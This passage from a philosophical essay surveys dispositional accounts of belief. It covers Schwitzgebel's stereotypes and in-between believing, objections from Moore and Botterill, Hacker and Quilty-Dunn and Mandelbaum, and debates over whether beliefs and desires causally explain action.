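Nobody could list all the dispositions that go with even one belief, so Schwitzgebel relies on stereotypes. A stereotype, in his sense, is a cluster of properties that people are apt to associate with a thing. The stereotypical tiger has stripes and four legs, but a tiger that has lost a leg is still a tiger. A dispositional stereotype is a cluster of dispositions. The one for being hot-tempered includes responding angrily to small provocations and cooling off slowly after a quarrel. People can produce such clusters even for beliefs they have never considered. Probably nobody has ever wondered whether Ed's bowling ball is full of custard, but anyone can say roughly how a person who believed it would behave if Ed were about to bowl.

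On this account, to believe something is just to match the stereotype for believing it "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects". No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. The disposition to feel assent when silently saying a sentence that expresses the belief comes closest to being sufficient, but people can feel assent to a sentence they don't properly understand, or while deceiving themselves.

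Schwitzgebel models his account on personality traits. An extravert enjoys parties, talks a lot and takes the lead in company, and being an extravert plausibly just means fitting this pattern well enough. Something in the extravert's brain is responsible for the pattern, but someone with a very different brain and the same dispositions would be just as extraverted.

Exceptions matter here as much as they did for fragile glasses. Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, but he is stingy and tells his guest he has none. Schwitzgebel says Joe has an excuse, meaning that his denial does not count at all against his having the belief. If Joe had no wish to lie, had understood the question, and still denied having beer, we would conclude that he did not realise it was there. The difference seems to be that stingy Joe departs from the stereotype only in a narrow range of circumstances, and goes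 to the fridge as before once the guest leaves.

Schwitzgebel considers a general principle based on this, that an excuse is whatever keeps a deviation contained. He decides that the principle would add nothing, since "other things being equal" already means that the generalisation still holds despite the exception. He relies on practised judgement instead, as scientists do with their generalisations. He can at least begin to fill in the clause. Joe will say that there is beer if he hears the question, understands the language and has not decided to lie. Some of these conditions are mental, but none of them mentions the belief about the beer.

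Which parts of a stereotype matter can also depend on why someone is asking about the belief. A child revising for a test reads that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 and remembers it, but she isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. A teacher who wants to know how she will do in a quiz on dates may say that she believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620, while one who wants to know whether she understands the history may hesitate to say so. Schwitzgebel thinks the teacher's purpose affects which description of the child's state of mind is most useful, not the state of mind itself.

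### Juliet's reactions

Juliet is a white philosophy professor who holds that people of all races are equally beautiful and deplores the racist standards of beauty around her. She praises black people's looks when asked about them, and she comments more readily on photographs of her black acquaintances' children than on those of her white acquaintances' children. But on the beach, her quickest judgements favour the white bathers. She has to make an effort to appreciate the old, sun-wrinkled black men in a photography exhibition, and to restrain her admiration for the white models in jeans advertisements. When she reflects, she suspects that she has these reactions.

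Schwitzgebel says that Juliet "kind of" believes that people of all races are equally beautiful. She fits the stereotype of someone who holds that belief in what she says and argues, but not in many of her spontaneous feelings. A full description of these dispositions leaves no further fact about what she believes "underneath it all". He calls such cases in-between believing.

Juliet is confident when she speaks but feels a strong pull the other way when she looks at people. This is different from uncertainty, because someone who was only 60 per cent sure that all races are equally beautiful would hesitate whenever the subject came up. It is fair to tell a colleague who wants to know which side Juliet will take in a debate that she believes all races are equally beautiful, but the same answer would mislead a gallery that wants an unbiased judge for a portrait prize.

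Forgetting produces another kind of in-between case. When Schwitzgebel wrote the 2002 paper, he was forgetting the telephone number of his old apartment in Berkeley. At first he could recite it easily, later he needed a prompt, and he expected that eventually he would only be able to pick it out from a list. At each stage he might be completely sure of the number in one situation and have no idea what it was in another.

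Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, object that this approach groups different kinds of case together. They think that a person who has half forgotten the name of an old friend, Konstantin, still has the name stored somewhere but has trouble recalling it. Juliet, they think, has no such trouble. She consciously believes in equal beauty, but some other informational state, below the level of consciousness, produces her reactions. They argue that describing both people only as partial matches to a stereotype leaves out this difference.

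However, a dispositionalist can describe at least part of this difference. A hint brings back the friend's name, and with it most of the other dispositions. No hint would do the same for Juliet, who has already thought hard about the matter. Schwitzgebel lists partial forgetting, self-deception and several other recognisable patterns of deviation, and says that one can then ask what causes them. Moore and Botterill accept that finding a representation in someone's head would not always settle what she really believes. Neither side thinks there must be a plain yes-or-no answer about whether Juliet has the belief. They disagree about whether the mechanism behind her reactions belongs in an account of what belief is.

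### Is the account circular?

Ines's belief about the beer consists partly of a disposition to form another belief, that there is something in the fridge. That second belief also consists of dispositions, some of them to form yet more beliefs. This raises the question of whether the account explains what a belief is.

A circular account can be informative if the circle is wide enough. A dictionary defines all its words using other words, and people still learn from it. Hacker, in *Of the Ontology of Belief*, rejects dispositionalism but recommends a method of this kind, which he calls connective analysis. It traces the links between belief and related concepts such as doubt, surprise and conviction, without trying to define any of them in simpler terms. For the dispositionalist, the circle is informative largely because some of the links lead outside it, to what people do and feel. If beliefs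 were linked only to other beliefs and desires, the account would fit any set of states with the same pattern of connections.

Schwitzgebel offers a bolder reply in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. He suggests that, ideally, one could use Lewis's method of Ramsification to remove all the terms for cognitive states together. This would leave a network described in terms of behaviour and conscious experience, with unnamed states as placeholders between them. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who criticise his view, had already remarked that the mental states in his cognitive dispositions would themselves be dispositions to act and feel.

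If this worked, the view would be reductive about attitudes but not about consciousness, since it would still use terms such as "feels surprise". In 2002, by contrast, Schwitzgebel said he was not attempting a reduction and conceded to Chisholm that nobody can replace all talk of belief with talk of some other kind.

Feelings would help distinguish beliefs from desires in the new network. In the toy theory about the umbrella, the belief that it is raining and the desire to stay dry differed only in their causes. Schwitzgebel's dispositions concern what a state leads to, so he cannot tell the two apart by their causes. But someone who believes that it is raining will be surprised to find the pavement dry, and someone who wants to stay dry will be annoyed to get soaked. Surprise also seems to depend less on what a person wants than alarm does. For example, a thief and a host would both be surprised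 to find the fridge empty, even if they wanted different things.

There are two obstacles. First, we have to write down a theory before we can replace its terms, and Schwitzgebel himself says that the dispositions cannot be finitely specified. Second, the meaning of "surprise" may already involve belief. Hacker, arguing against David Hume's view that belief is a special feeling, points out that people feel surprised when something they believed turns out to be false. If that is part of what "surprise" means, defining belief in terms of surprise is still circular. Schwitzgebel could try to identify surprise by how it feels, perhaps as a kind of jolt, but a jolt alone does not show what the person was surprised about.

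Alternatively, a dispositionalist can say that she never attempted a reduction. Schwitzgebel's 2002 account was meant to help people decide, one case at a time, whether somebody believes a particular thing. In one of his examples, Geraldine sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana, but she feels suspicious when he slouches home late with bloodshot eyes, and she sees through his excuses. "Suspicious" is a mental term, but we may use it if the aim is to describe Geraldine's state of mind. Bantegnie's aim is similarly modest. He wants to understand what people ordinarily mean by "belief", and regards the search for necessary and sufficient conditions as hopeless. Ryle gives an open-ended list of what someone who believes the ice is thin says, feels and imagines, and this too is best read as a description rather than a reduction.

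This answers the charge of circularity, but it also means that someone with no mental concepts could not learn the concept of belief from the account. Nor would the account persuade someone who doubts that beliefs exist, because she would also doubt that suspicions and conclusions exist. Eliminating all the cognitive terms together would do more to persuade her, if anyone could do it.

### Does every belief have a stereotype?

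In their second objection, which they call the argument from interactive function, Moore and Botterill use Chisholm and Geach's point about behaviourism against stereotypes. Most people who believed a cup contained hemlock would not drink from it, but Socrates believed this and drank. Moore and Botterill do not think that calling the usual response a stereotype and the others exceptions solves the problem.

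Moore and Botterill concede that some beliefs have something like a stereotype. The belief that there is beer in the fridge seems to have one because so many people like beer, though someone who abhors alcohol might respond by throwing the beer out or leaving the house. Other beliefs affect what people do in ways too varied for any stereotype. On coming to believe that it is half past six in the morning, one person pulls up the duvet and another leaps out of bed to catch a train, while people at an airport or on a battlefield respond differently again. Some beliefs, such as the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena, have little to do with anyone's everyday wants, and the only obvious disposition is to say so when asked, if one wishes to be informative. Moore and Botterill conclude that most beliefs have no stereotype. They compare Schwitzgebel's approach to defining the distance between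 two places by how long it takes to travel from one to the other, with limping as a special case.

Schwitzgebel could reply with an example from his later paper. Believing that plaid dungarees are hideous normally disposes people not to wear them, but a woman who wants to put off a suitor might choose them for that very reason. Schwitzgebel counts the disposition to do so as part of the belief, so he can count the teetotaller's readiness to throw out the beer in the same way. The belief about Napoleon also involves more dispositions than Moore and Botterill allow, since they consider mainly what the believer would say. Whatever she wants, she is also disposed to conclude that he died on an island, and to be puzzled by a film in which he dies in Moscow.

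Nobody has learned a list of the dispositions that belong to a belief. We derive them from what the person believes, by working out what follows if Napoleon died on St Helena, or what it would make sense to do if one found dungarees hideous and wanted to be rid of somebody. Moore and Botterill say something similar when they describe beliefs as information that people put to use in endlessly varied ways. This doesn't refute Schwitzgebel, because a belief could still consist in the dispositions that we derive, but it does suggest that "stereotype" is the wrong word. People draw on a stock of associations when they think of a greedy man, whereas working out what a believer would do seems to involve something more like a rule, perhaps one like Stalnaker's.

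Owens gives up the idea that each attitude has its own stereotype. On his view, people use the language of belief and desire to describe someone's whole dispositional profile, meaning all her behavioural, phenomenal and cognitive dispositions. This fits the umbrella argument well, because "Bob believes that it is raining and wants to get wet" helps to describe a man who leaves his umbrella in the hall, and neither half of the sentence has to correspond to its own pattern of dispositions.

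The difficulty for Owens is that people often attribute a single belief and nothing else. Someone who learns that Bob believes it is raining learns something, even with no idea what Bob wants. Owens could say that this narrows down the possible profiles, just as learning that a number is even narrows down the possible numbers. He would then have to say which profiles the belief rules out, which means saying what it would lead to in combination with each set of desires. The result would look much like one of Schwitzgebel's stereotypes with all the exceptions stated.

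### Keeping to the surface

None of these descriptions mentions what goes on in anyone's brain. Schwitzgebel calls his view a form of superficialism. A superficialist about a property holds that some class of readily observed facts settles whether a thing has it, and that deeper facts do not matter. For example, someone who thinks beauty is only skin-deep is a superficialist about beauty. The superficial facts have to constitute the property, not just always accompany it.

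Behaviourists and interpretationists are also superficialists about belief, but for them the surface consists only of what people do and the circumstances in which they do it. Schwitzgebel also includes what people feel and think. To find out whether Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, believes that returns are due on April 15, a liberal dispositionalist will therefore ask how he would behave and whether he would feel dismay on waking up on April 16 with his return unfinished.

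Schwitzgebel defends superficialism in three ways, the first of which is an appeal to intuition. He imagines visitors from the star Beta Hydri who trade two ounces of gold for an ounce of molybdenum, say in English that molybdenum is worth more, feel a pleasant swelling in their shoulders when such a trade succeeds, and picture the applause awaiting them at home. He thinks ordinary people would say that the visitors value molybdenum over gold, without waiting for a biologist to examine them. Now suppose a brain scanner finds in Andi's head whatever inner state a rival theory identifies with believing that giraffes are born six feet tall. Andi says that they are probably born no more than three feet tall, and is astonished when a zookeeper corrects her. It would be strange to insist that she had believed all along that they are born six feet tall.

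These verdicts are persuasive, although Schwitzgebel relies on his own sense of what most people would say. He admits that intuitions are less clear when some parts of the surface are present without the others. If a creature behaved in every way as if it found dungarees hideous but had no experiences at all, people would probably disagree about whether it believed they were hideous. If the same behavior came with a feeling of delight at the sight of them, or with only the sound of a trumpet, most would be reluctant to say that it believed this. A rival theorist may also object that the example of Andi is unfair, because on many theories an inner state counts as a belief only if it tends to affect what the person says and does.

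The second defence is pragmatic. People care about one another's beliefs because they care what others would do, feel and infer. Suppose Trina and Jordan share all the dispositions that go with finding dungarees hideous, but have very different inner workings. If we said that Trina "believes" dungarees are hideous while Jordan "schmelieves" it, we would soon want a third word for what they have in common, and would use it for new acquaintances whose inner workings we knew nothing about. Schwitzgebel thinks "belief" already is, or should be, that word. The argument shows that a general word would be useful, but not that the narrower words would be useless, since a doctor treating Trina and Jordan for memory loss would need to know how each of them worked.

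The third defence is against the complaint that superficialism is unscientific. Schwitzgebel says that research on the architecture of the human mind is valuable but produces a science only of humans, or perhaps of mammals. A general account of belief, which might also apply to aliens or conscious machines, should not depend too closely on how humans happen to work. Personality psychologists study extraversion without defining it by brain structure, and their work is still considered scientific.

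Schwitzgebel adds that looking for stored beliefs raises questions that may have no answers. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and perhaps fewer than 127. How many of these beliefs are stored in her head? On his account, the stereotypes for these beliefs overlap. A person who would look for the missing planet on a chart of seven partly matches several stereotypes at once, and it becomes gradually sillier to describe her as having each belief as the numbers rise. Different kinds of attitude can overlap too. Ethan, a neighbour of Schwitzgebel's, owned an expensive truck but could not afford a four-year college. If he generally lived as someone who put his truck first, we can say that he wanted the truck more, valued it more or believed it was more important, and these would be only slightly different descriptions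 of the same pattern.

### Is believing a disposition at all?

Hacker thinks that dispositionalists have misunderstood what human dispositions are. He argues that, in the ordinary sense, they are mainly susceptibilities of health and traits of temperament or personality, such as irascibility and tact. They are general and fairly lasting, and nobody has one without ever showing it. A glass may be fragile and never break, but a person who is never cheerful does not have a cheerful disposition. Beliefs are different, because someone may believe a piece of gossip for a few moments, forget it, and never act on it.

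This counts against the comparison with personality traits, but less against the view itself. Schwitzgebel says that, as a rule of thumb, someone has a disposition if a certain conditional is true of her, and such a conditional may be true only briefly and never be tested. Hacker anticipates this sort of reply and argues that belief is not a tendency to act as if something were true either. In Stalin's Russia, prudent people acted as if Stalin were a benevolent leader without believing it. Foxes act as if protein were nutritious, but it would be absurd to say they have an opinion about it. And someone may believe that Kublai Khan had a Nestorian Christian wife without any tendency to act on that belief.

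The examples work well against a behaviourist. But a liberal dispositionalist can answer that the prudent Muscovite does not silently admire Stalin when alone, that the fox draws no conclusions about protein, and that the student of Kublai Khan would be surprised to read that Kublai never married.

Two of Hacker's other arguments are harder to answer. If Ines believes that there is beer in the fridge and there isn't, she is wrong. But a man is neither right nor wrong merely because he is irascible, so a dispositional account needs to explain why having certain dispositions makes Ines wrong. Schwitzgebel's account does not explain this. Stalnaker's definition suggests that she is wrong because her dispositions would tend to satisfy her desires if there were beer in the fridge, when in fact there is none.

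Hacker also observes that "I believe that there is beer in the fridge, but there isn't" is a kind of contradiction, whereas "I tend to act as if there were beer in the fridge, but there isn't" only makes one wonder why the speaker behaves so oddly. A dispositionalist can explain part of this difference by pointing out that readiness to deny that there is beer is a serious departure from the stereotype for believing that there is. But Juliet could say, "I mostly react like someone who thinks white people more beautiful, but they aren't", as a candid remark about herself, while "I believe that white people are more beautiful, but they aren't" would be baffling. Hacker's point is a problem mainly for those who, like Bantegnie, want to capture what people mean by "belief". Someone who says only what believing consists in can accept that two descriptions of the same condition are not interchangeable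 when people talk about themselves.

### Are such beliefs real?

If a belief is only a pattern of dispositions, one might doubt that it is fully real. In *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), Krzysztof Posłajko defends a position he calls minimal non-realism. As Bantegnie describes it, the view is that some of what people say about beliefs is true, so beliefs exist, but they are not real because they are not natural properties. To be natural, roughly, they would have to form a natural kind, have causal effects, and have content that can be explained naturalistically. Posłajko takes dispositionalism as a precedent, because dispositionalists deny that beliefs are what Devin Curry calls "cogs in a cognitive architecture".

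Bantegnie objects that this settles the question against dispositions in advance. He proposes two tests that a disposition could pass. The first is whether the dispositions that make up a belief cluster by law, so that whoever has some of them reliably has the rest. Psychologists would have to find out whether they do, and beliefs are real only if so. The second is whether the dispositions have the same categorical basis in all believers, which is a question for neuroscientists. If they do, beliefs are real.

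The clustering test might well give different results for different beliefs. Most people who are ready to say that there is beer in the fridge are surely also ready to look for it there and to be surprised if they don't find it. Juliet's reactions don't match what she says she believes, and Schwitzgebel suspects that many people are like her on large matters of morality and self-image. The dispositions would also cluster only in combination with a person's other attitudes, so any law about them would have to allow for what the person wants.

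Bantegnie does not say what follows if believers turn out to have different bases, but it would be odd to conclude that their beliefs were unreal. A china cup and an old parchment are fragile for different reasons, and both really are fragile. If a shared basis were required, human beliefs could become unreal when Rudolfo arrived, even though no human had changed.

Posłajko also argues that the ordinary concept of belief is misleading, because it is a concept of inner states that cause behaviour and there are no such states. Bantegnie finds this puzzling, because whether beliefs are natural properties does not depend on what ordinary people think about them. And if the concept requires inner causes that do not exist, it is hard to see how Posłajko can still say that people have beliefs. Curry, an interpretationist, disputes Posłajko's premise. He argued in a 2018 paper that there is little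 evidence that people think of beliefs as inner causes.

Schwitzgebel suspects that ordinary thought contains both strands. People talk as if beliefs were stored items, but they would also say that a creature with unfamiliar insides, or none, had beliefs if it lived as a believer does. He thinks philosophers may sharpen the concept in either direction and should choose the more useful one. In 2002 he went further and compared asking what belief "really is" to asking whether an ace is really the highest card, whatever the game. More recently he has said beliefs are real enough, as fish are, which people can recognise, count and eat although "fish" is not a natural kind.

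## Can a disposition explain why an agent acts?

Ines went to the fridge because she wanted a beer. Most people would accept this as an explanation. But if wanting a beer just is being disposed to get one, the explanation seems to mean only that she went to get a beer because she was disposed to get one. It then seems no better than the medical student's explanation in Molière's *Le Malade imaginaire* that opium sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to send people to sleep.

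The student's answer is empty because the question was why opium has this power. Schroeder (2019), in *Reasons, Causes, Desires, and Dispositions*, points out that a similar answer can be acceptable when the question is why someone fell asleep. If Jones fell asleep after taking opium, he may have been exhausted, so it is informative to hear that opium is soporific. Ines, too, might have gone to the fridge for milk, or to find out why it was humming. "She wanted a beer" rules these out, and it suggests that she would have gone to the shop if the fridge had been empty. The explanation therefore has some content, but it is harder to say whether it is causal.

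### Boasting from vanity

Ryle thought there were two ways to explain why a glass broke. We can say that a stone hit it, which names the event that caused the breakage. We can also say that it was brittle, which tells us how the glass would behave under various conditions rather than naming an event. He thought motives explain actions in the way that brittleness explains the breakage. For him, "he boasted from vanity" means that the man boasted, and that whenever he sees a chance to win other people's admiration and envy, he does whatever he thinks will win them. It does not mean that a pang of vanity made him boast.

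Ryle called general statements of this kind "inference tickets", because they entitle us to predict and explain what a thing does. He accepted that brittleness does not explain why the glass broke at ten o'clock rather than at nine. The stone hitting it explains the timing, just as a particular event, perhaps a rival's remark about his new car, set off the boast.

Elizabeth Anscombe objected that a man could boast from vanity even if he did so only once in his life. Alvarez (2015), in *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions*, agrees, and adds that nobody could be vain without sometimes acting from vanity, so we must be able to recognise the motive in single acts before we can attribute the trait. She concludes that motives are familiar patterns connecting a person's aims and beliefs with what he does, rather than dispositions. Someone acts from revenge, for example, if he aims to harm a person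 who has harmed him and believes his action will do so. Such an explanation redescribes the action, as when Ryle says that a bird is flying south because it is migrating, although the migrating and the flying are a single process.

Anscombe's objection shows that a motive need not be a character trait, but a desire could still be a short-lived disposition. Schroeder describes a stingy man who one day gives a beggar £50. The man has no generous disposition in the ordinary sense, but for two minutes he may be disposed to help this beggar, and would have crossed the street to do so. Schroeder calls such "fleeting dispositions" pseudo-explanations, because he thinks a disposition explains an act only by showing that it fits a regular pattern. This requirement seems too strict. If a wire were live for only a second, that would still help explain why someone who touched it then got a shock.

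### Two reasons for buying a bicycle

Ryle discussed a man who gives up a well-paid post for a humble government job. The man may have done it out of patriotism or to avoid military service. Ryle would first ask him, though he warned that the man may not be frank even with himself. Ryle would then look at the rest of the man's conduct to see whether he is timid and hates regimentation, or cares little for money and would sacrifice anything to help win the war.

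But the man may be both timid and patriotic, and may have acted from only one of these dispositions. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson argued that a reason someone has for doing something is the reason he does it only if it causes the action.

Schroeder's main example is a bicycle he has just bought. He says he wants to go on weekend tours when it gets warmer, but a sceptical friend may suspect he wants to look sporty in front of his neighbours. Suppose he has both desires. A dispositionalist who doesn't want to mention inner causes can ask what he would have done if things had been different. If he bought the bicycle for touring, he would have bought it even if his neighbours had moved away the week before, but not if his doctor had forbidden long rides. If he bought it to impress the neighbours, it would be the other way round.

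This doesn't work if each desire was strong enough on its own. He would then have bought the bicycle without the neighbours or in spite of the doctor, so the purchase did not depend on either desire in particular. He may have acted on both, but it also seems possible that he acted only on his wish to go touring, even though his vanity would have been enough. Davidson can say that one desire caused the purchase and the other didn't. A dispositionalist could look for finer differences, such as whether he asked the shopkeeper about panniers or about the paintwork. If she found none, she could say that there is no further fact, as Schwitzgebel says about what Juliet believes "underneath it all". That is less plausible here, because the question is what led to a particular event, not how best to describe someone's general state of mind.

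Davidson considered the objection that reasons cannot be causes because they are states or dispositions, not events. He replied that we often cite states as causes, as when we say that a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect or that a plate broke because it had a crack. Alvarez points out that Ryle and Davidson both think that causes are, strictly speaking, events, and that some event triggers each action. They disagree about what a disposition is. For Davidson, it is a state that helps to bring about the action, and a physicist might describe the same state in other terms. For Ryle, having a disposition is being liable to act or change in certain ways when certain conditions hold, not being in a state.

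### Causes that go astray

Schroeder shows that a desire can cause an action without being the reason for it. Suppose he mentions a half-hearted plan for cycling tours to an acquaintance, who then describes how badly the local bicycle shop is doing. Schroeder buys a bicycle there out of pity for the owner. His plan to go touring helps cause the purchase, because without it the acquaintance would not have mentioned the shop, but he does not buy the bicycle in order to go touring. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson thought nobody could specify the right way for a reason to cause an action.

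John Hyman argued in *Desires, Dispositions and Deviant Causal Chains* (2013) and in a later book that such chains need not trouble anyone who thinks desires are causes. In one of his examples, a man takes a sleeping drug before driving, becomes drowsy, crashes the car and knocks himself out. The drug caused him to lose consciousness, but his loss of consciousness did not manifest the drug's power to induce sleep. Similarly, buying a bicycle out of pity is an effect of the plan to go touring but not a manifestation of it. The distinction between manifestations and side effects applies to drugs and glasses as well as to desires, so deviant chains are not a special problem about the mind. Hyman does not say what makes an effect a manifestation, but we can know that the driver's drug is a sleeping drug without an account of this.

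Schroeder objects that we cannot trace how our long-standing desires cause our actions. For all he knows, he would never have bought his bicycle if he had not cared what his neighbours thought. If a person's reason for acting is whichever desire caused the action in the right way, he can hardly ever know his own reasons. Following Wittgenstein, he proposes that a person's reason is whatever they would sincerely give as their reason. On this view, people cannot be mistaken about their reasons, just as they cannot be mistaken about whether something feels painful to them.

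This makes people's reasons easy to know, but it makes self-deception about them impossible. Suppose a man sincerely says that he bought a bicycle for touring, but he never leaves his street and always rides when the neighbours are out in their gardens. He seems to be wrong about why he bought it. Schroeder has shown that it can be hard to know which desire led to an action, but that doesn't mean there is no fact about which one did.

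### Is the disposition itself a cause?

In *Desires, Dispositions and the Explanation of Action*, Alvarez says most philosophers now think that desires explain actions causally, as other dispositions explain their manifestations. She has doubts about this view because desires seem to differ in an important way from the dispositions of inanimate things.

One defense of the majority view appeals to a disposition's categorical basis, such as the molecular structure that makes a glass fragile. If fragility just is that structure, as Mumford holds, then fragility causes the glass to break. But if Prior is right that fragility is a further property, the molecular structure alone causes the breaking.

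Bantegnie denies that dispositions are causes. On his view, an action that manifests a belief is part of what believing consists in, not an effect of the belief. Schroeder agrees that dispositional explanations are not causal. Saying that a man often scratches his chin does not tell us what makes him do it. Schroeder thinks people miss this because they can easily move from some dispositions to their material basis, as from fragility to glass or from flammability to petrol. They cannot do the same with politeness or stinginess, because nobody knows the material basis of either.

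Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, argue that dispositionalists face a problem whether or not they treat beliefs as causes. If Ines believes that the shop shuts at ten and that it is past ten, these beliefs cause her to conclude that the shop is shut. A dispositionalist who denies that beliefs are causes cannot explain this. One who says that the causes are the beliefs' categorical bases, the states that underlie the dispositions, has to say what those states are. No belief corresponds to a particular area or type of activity in the brain, so the neural basis of a belief would be an enormous list of unrelated states, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum doubt that such a list could account for reliable behaviour. If the basis is psychological, the only candidates they know of are mental representations, and accepting those would make the dispositionalist a representationalist.

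Their point about the brain is not convincing. A state of Ines's brain can cause her to open the fridge even if something quite different would cause Rudolfo to open it. But they may still be right that the best explanation of how people reason involves representations. Whether they are right depends on the psychological evidence.

### "Because she believed it"

Frances Egan argued in 1995 that our ordinary use of "because" counts against philosophers who deny that beliefs explain actions causally. We say "She quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health", and also "The fire started because the electrical system was overloaded". In the second sentence, "because" clearly introduces a cause. Egan sees no reason to think it works differently in the first, and she places the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees.

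Bantegnie replies that many explanations with "because" are not causal. For example, seven is prime because only one and seven divide it, and a room is colder because its air molecules have less kinetic energy. He also thinks Egan misdescribes dispositionalism when she discusses how people acquire beliefs. In another of her examples, a man believes he is about to lose his job because he saw a memo criticising his work. A dispositionalist can say that seeing the memo caused him to acquire the dispositions that make up this belief.

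Egan also argued that psychologists treat beliefs, desires and character traits as causes of behaviour. Bantegnie answers that character traits are plausibly dispositions, and so are not causes. Both assume that dispositions are not causes. Someone who identifies a disposition with its basis will reject this assumption, but can still accept what both say about traits being dispositions.

Schwitzgebel can accept Egan's reading of "because" without giving up his view. He allows that dispositions may cause their manifestations but does not commit to it, because he does not want his account of belief to depend on a disputed theory of dispositions. In 2002 he was even willing to identify a belief with its categorical basis, if the laws of nature ensured that anyone with this basis had the right dispositions.

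Curry's *Beliefs as inner causes* (2018) gives a more general reason to doubt Egan's argument. Curry borrows Ned Hall's distinction between two kinds of causation, dependence and production. An event depends on an earlier one if it would not have happened without it, and the earlier event produces the later one if it is part of the mechanism that brings the later one about. For example, Curry's niece confesses a misdeed to her mother because she believes that her mother loves her unconditionally. Ryle could readily agree that her confession depends on this belief, since she would not have confessed without it. But saying that the belief is a part of her mental machinery that produced the confession is a further claim.

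Curry reviewed psychological research on how people attribute beliefs and explain behaviour. He reports that psychologists often assume, citing Davidson, that ordinary people think of beliefs as producing behaviour, but offer no evidence for this. By about the age of four, most children can tell what someone else mistakenly believes, but they could surely do this without any view about mental mechanisms. Curry thinks that recent experiments by Ian Apperly, Bertram Malle, Henry Wellman and Tania Lombrozo fit better with Ryle's idea that people use beliefs to see what someone does as part of a broader pattern in that person's life.

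If Curry is right, "because" in Egan's sentence about smoking may mean only that the woman would not have quit without her belief. But this does not answer Davidson. In Schroeder's example, each of the two desires was strong enough on its own, so the purchase depended on neither, and we still cannot tell which one led to it. Curry's review also concerns only how people think about beliefs, and he allows that cognitive scientists may still do well to model beliefs as inner causes.

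### The evidence for stored representations

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think we should look at psychologists' findings on how people acquire, store and change beliefs. They argue that if the best explanation of these findings involves structured mental representations, then beliefs are relations to such representations. A structured representation has parts that can recur in others, as the word "tiger" recurs in many sentences.

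In work that Jerome Bruner and colleagues published in 1956, people sorted a pack of cards. Those who had to make a pile of spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than those who had to make a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although the two piles contain the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who use this as one of their examples, explain the difference by saying that the slower group represented their task with two negations and had to translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart" before they could act. A dispositionalist can say that one group was disposed to sort quickly and the other slowly, but this only restates the result without explaining it.

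A study by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues (2012) bears more directly on reasoning. Participants read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". Flashing a 3 too briefly for them to notice it then made them quicker to respond to an 8, but flashing an 8 did not make them quicker to respond to a 3. This suggests that the participants unconsciously drew the valid inference and not the invalid one, and that their minds were sensitive to the form of the sentence. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite no other study of this effect. They have stronger evidence for semantic priming, in which people who have just read "doctor" are quicker to recognise "nurse" as a word than "tree". Psychologists have confirmed this many times, but it shows that related concepts are linked in memory, which a dispositionalist about belief can accept.

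They also rely heavily on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. In an experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959), participants spent a long time turning knobs, a deliberately boring task. The experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that it had been fun. Those who received $1 later reported liking the task more than those who received $20 did. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain that $20 was enough to justify a lie, but $1 was not. People who had lied for $1 therefore had evidence that they had behaved badly, which conflicted with their belief that they were good people. They unconsciously removed the conflict by coming to believe that the task was fun.

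Later evidence for this explanation is mixed. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues published a study of nearly 5,000 people in 39 laboratories, based on a later version of the experiment in which people write essays against their own opinions. The theory predicts that people will change their minds more if they feel free to refuse, but the researchers found no significant difference. People who wrote against their opinions did change their attitudes more than people who wrote about a neutral subject. Even if dissonance works as Festinger thought, it shows that beliefs interact, not that they have the structure of sentences. The findings about sorting and inference are better evidence of that structure.

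### Which belief sent Cynthia to the fridge?

In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel (2023) argues that representationalists are wrong to identify each belief with a representation in the head, though he does not deny that people have representations. He calls the view he opposes "industrial-strength" representationalism. On this view, someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge normally has a representation with exactly that content. Such a representation is either present or absent, and the person acts rationally when particular representations of this kind become active and interact with her desires.

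Suppose Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. She believes there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door, that there are at least three cheap beers in the kitchen, and so on. If such beliefs can vary in nine respects, such as brand and location, with ten possibilities for each, there are a billion of them. If each is a stored representation, there must be a fact about which of them caused her to go to the fridge. Schwitzgebel calls this the Problem of Causal Specification. He thinks looking for the answer would be like looking for the one correct sentence that states the cause of the First World War.

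The Problem of Tacit Belief is about which representations Cynthia has stored. Representationalists usually say that she stores a few core beliefs and that her other beliefs are tacit, meaning she can quickly derive them from the core ones. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), an excerpt from the same paper, Schwitzgebel replies that this view attributes too many beliefs to people. For example, a number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, since 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, but most people do not believe it until they have done the sum. He also doubts that experiments could distinguish core beliefs from tacit ones.

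Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think reaction times could help. If someone has stored the belief that there are eight planets, she should confirm it faster than she confirms that there are fewer than 127, which she has to infer. But they admit that recalling a stored password she rarely uses may take longer than working out something new. Schwitzgebel objects that the time it takes to understand a question would also affect the results. So reaction times may provide some evidence, but it would be hard to use them to decide whether Cynthia has stored a belief about beer or one about Lucky Lager.

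The third difficulty is the Problem of Indiscrete Belief, which concerns people like Juliet and beliefs that change gradually. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum have a better reply to this. Like Moore and Botterill, they can say that a half-forgotten name is still stored but hard to retrieve. They think Juliet has both egalitarian and racist beliefs in separate parts of memory, and that she draws on one set when she speaks and the other when she reacts without thinking. Moore and Botterill add that people store beliefs in several formats, which makes representationalism more flexible still. But the more complicated the storage, the less reason we have to expect one stored item for each belief we attribute to someone.

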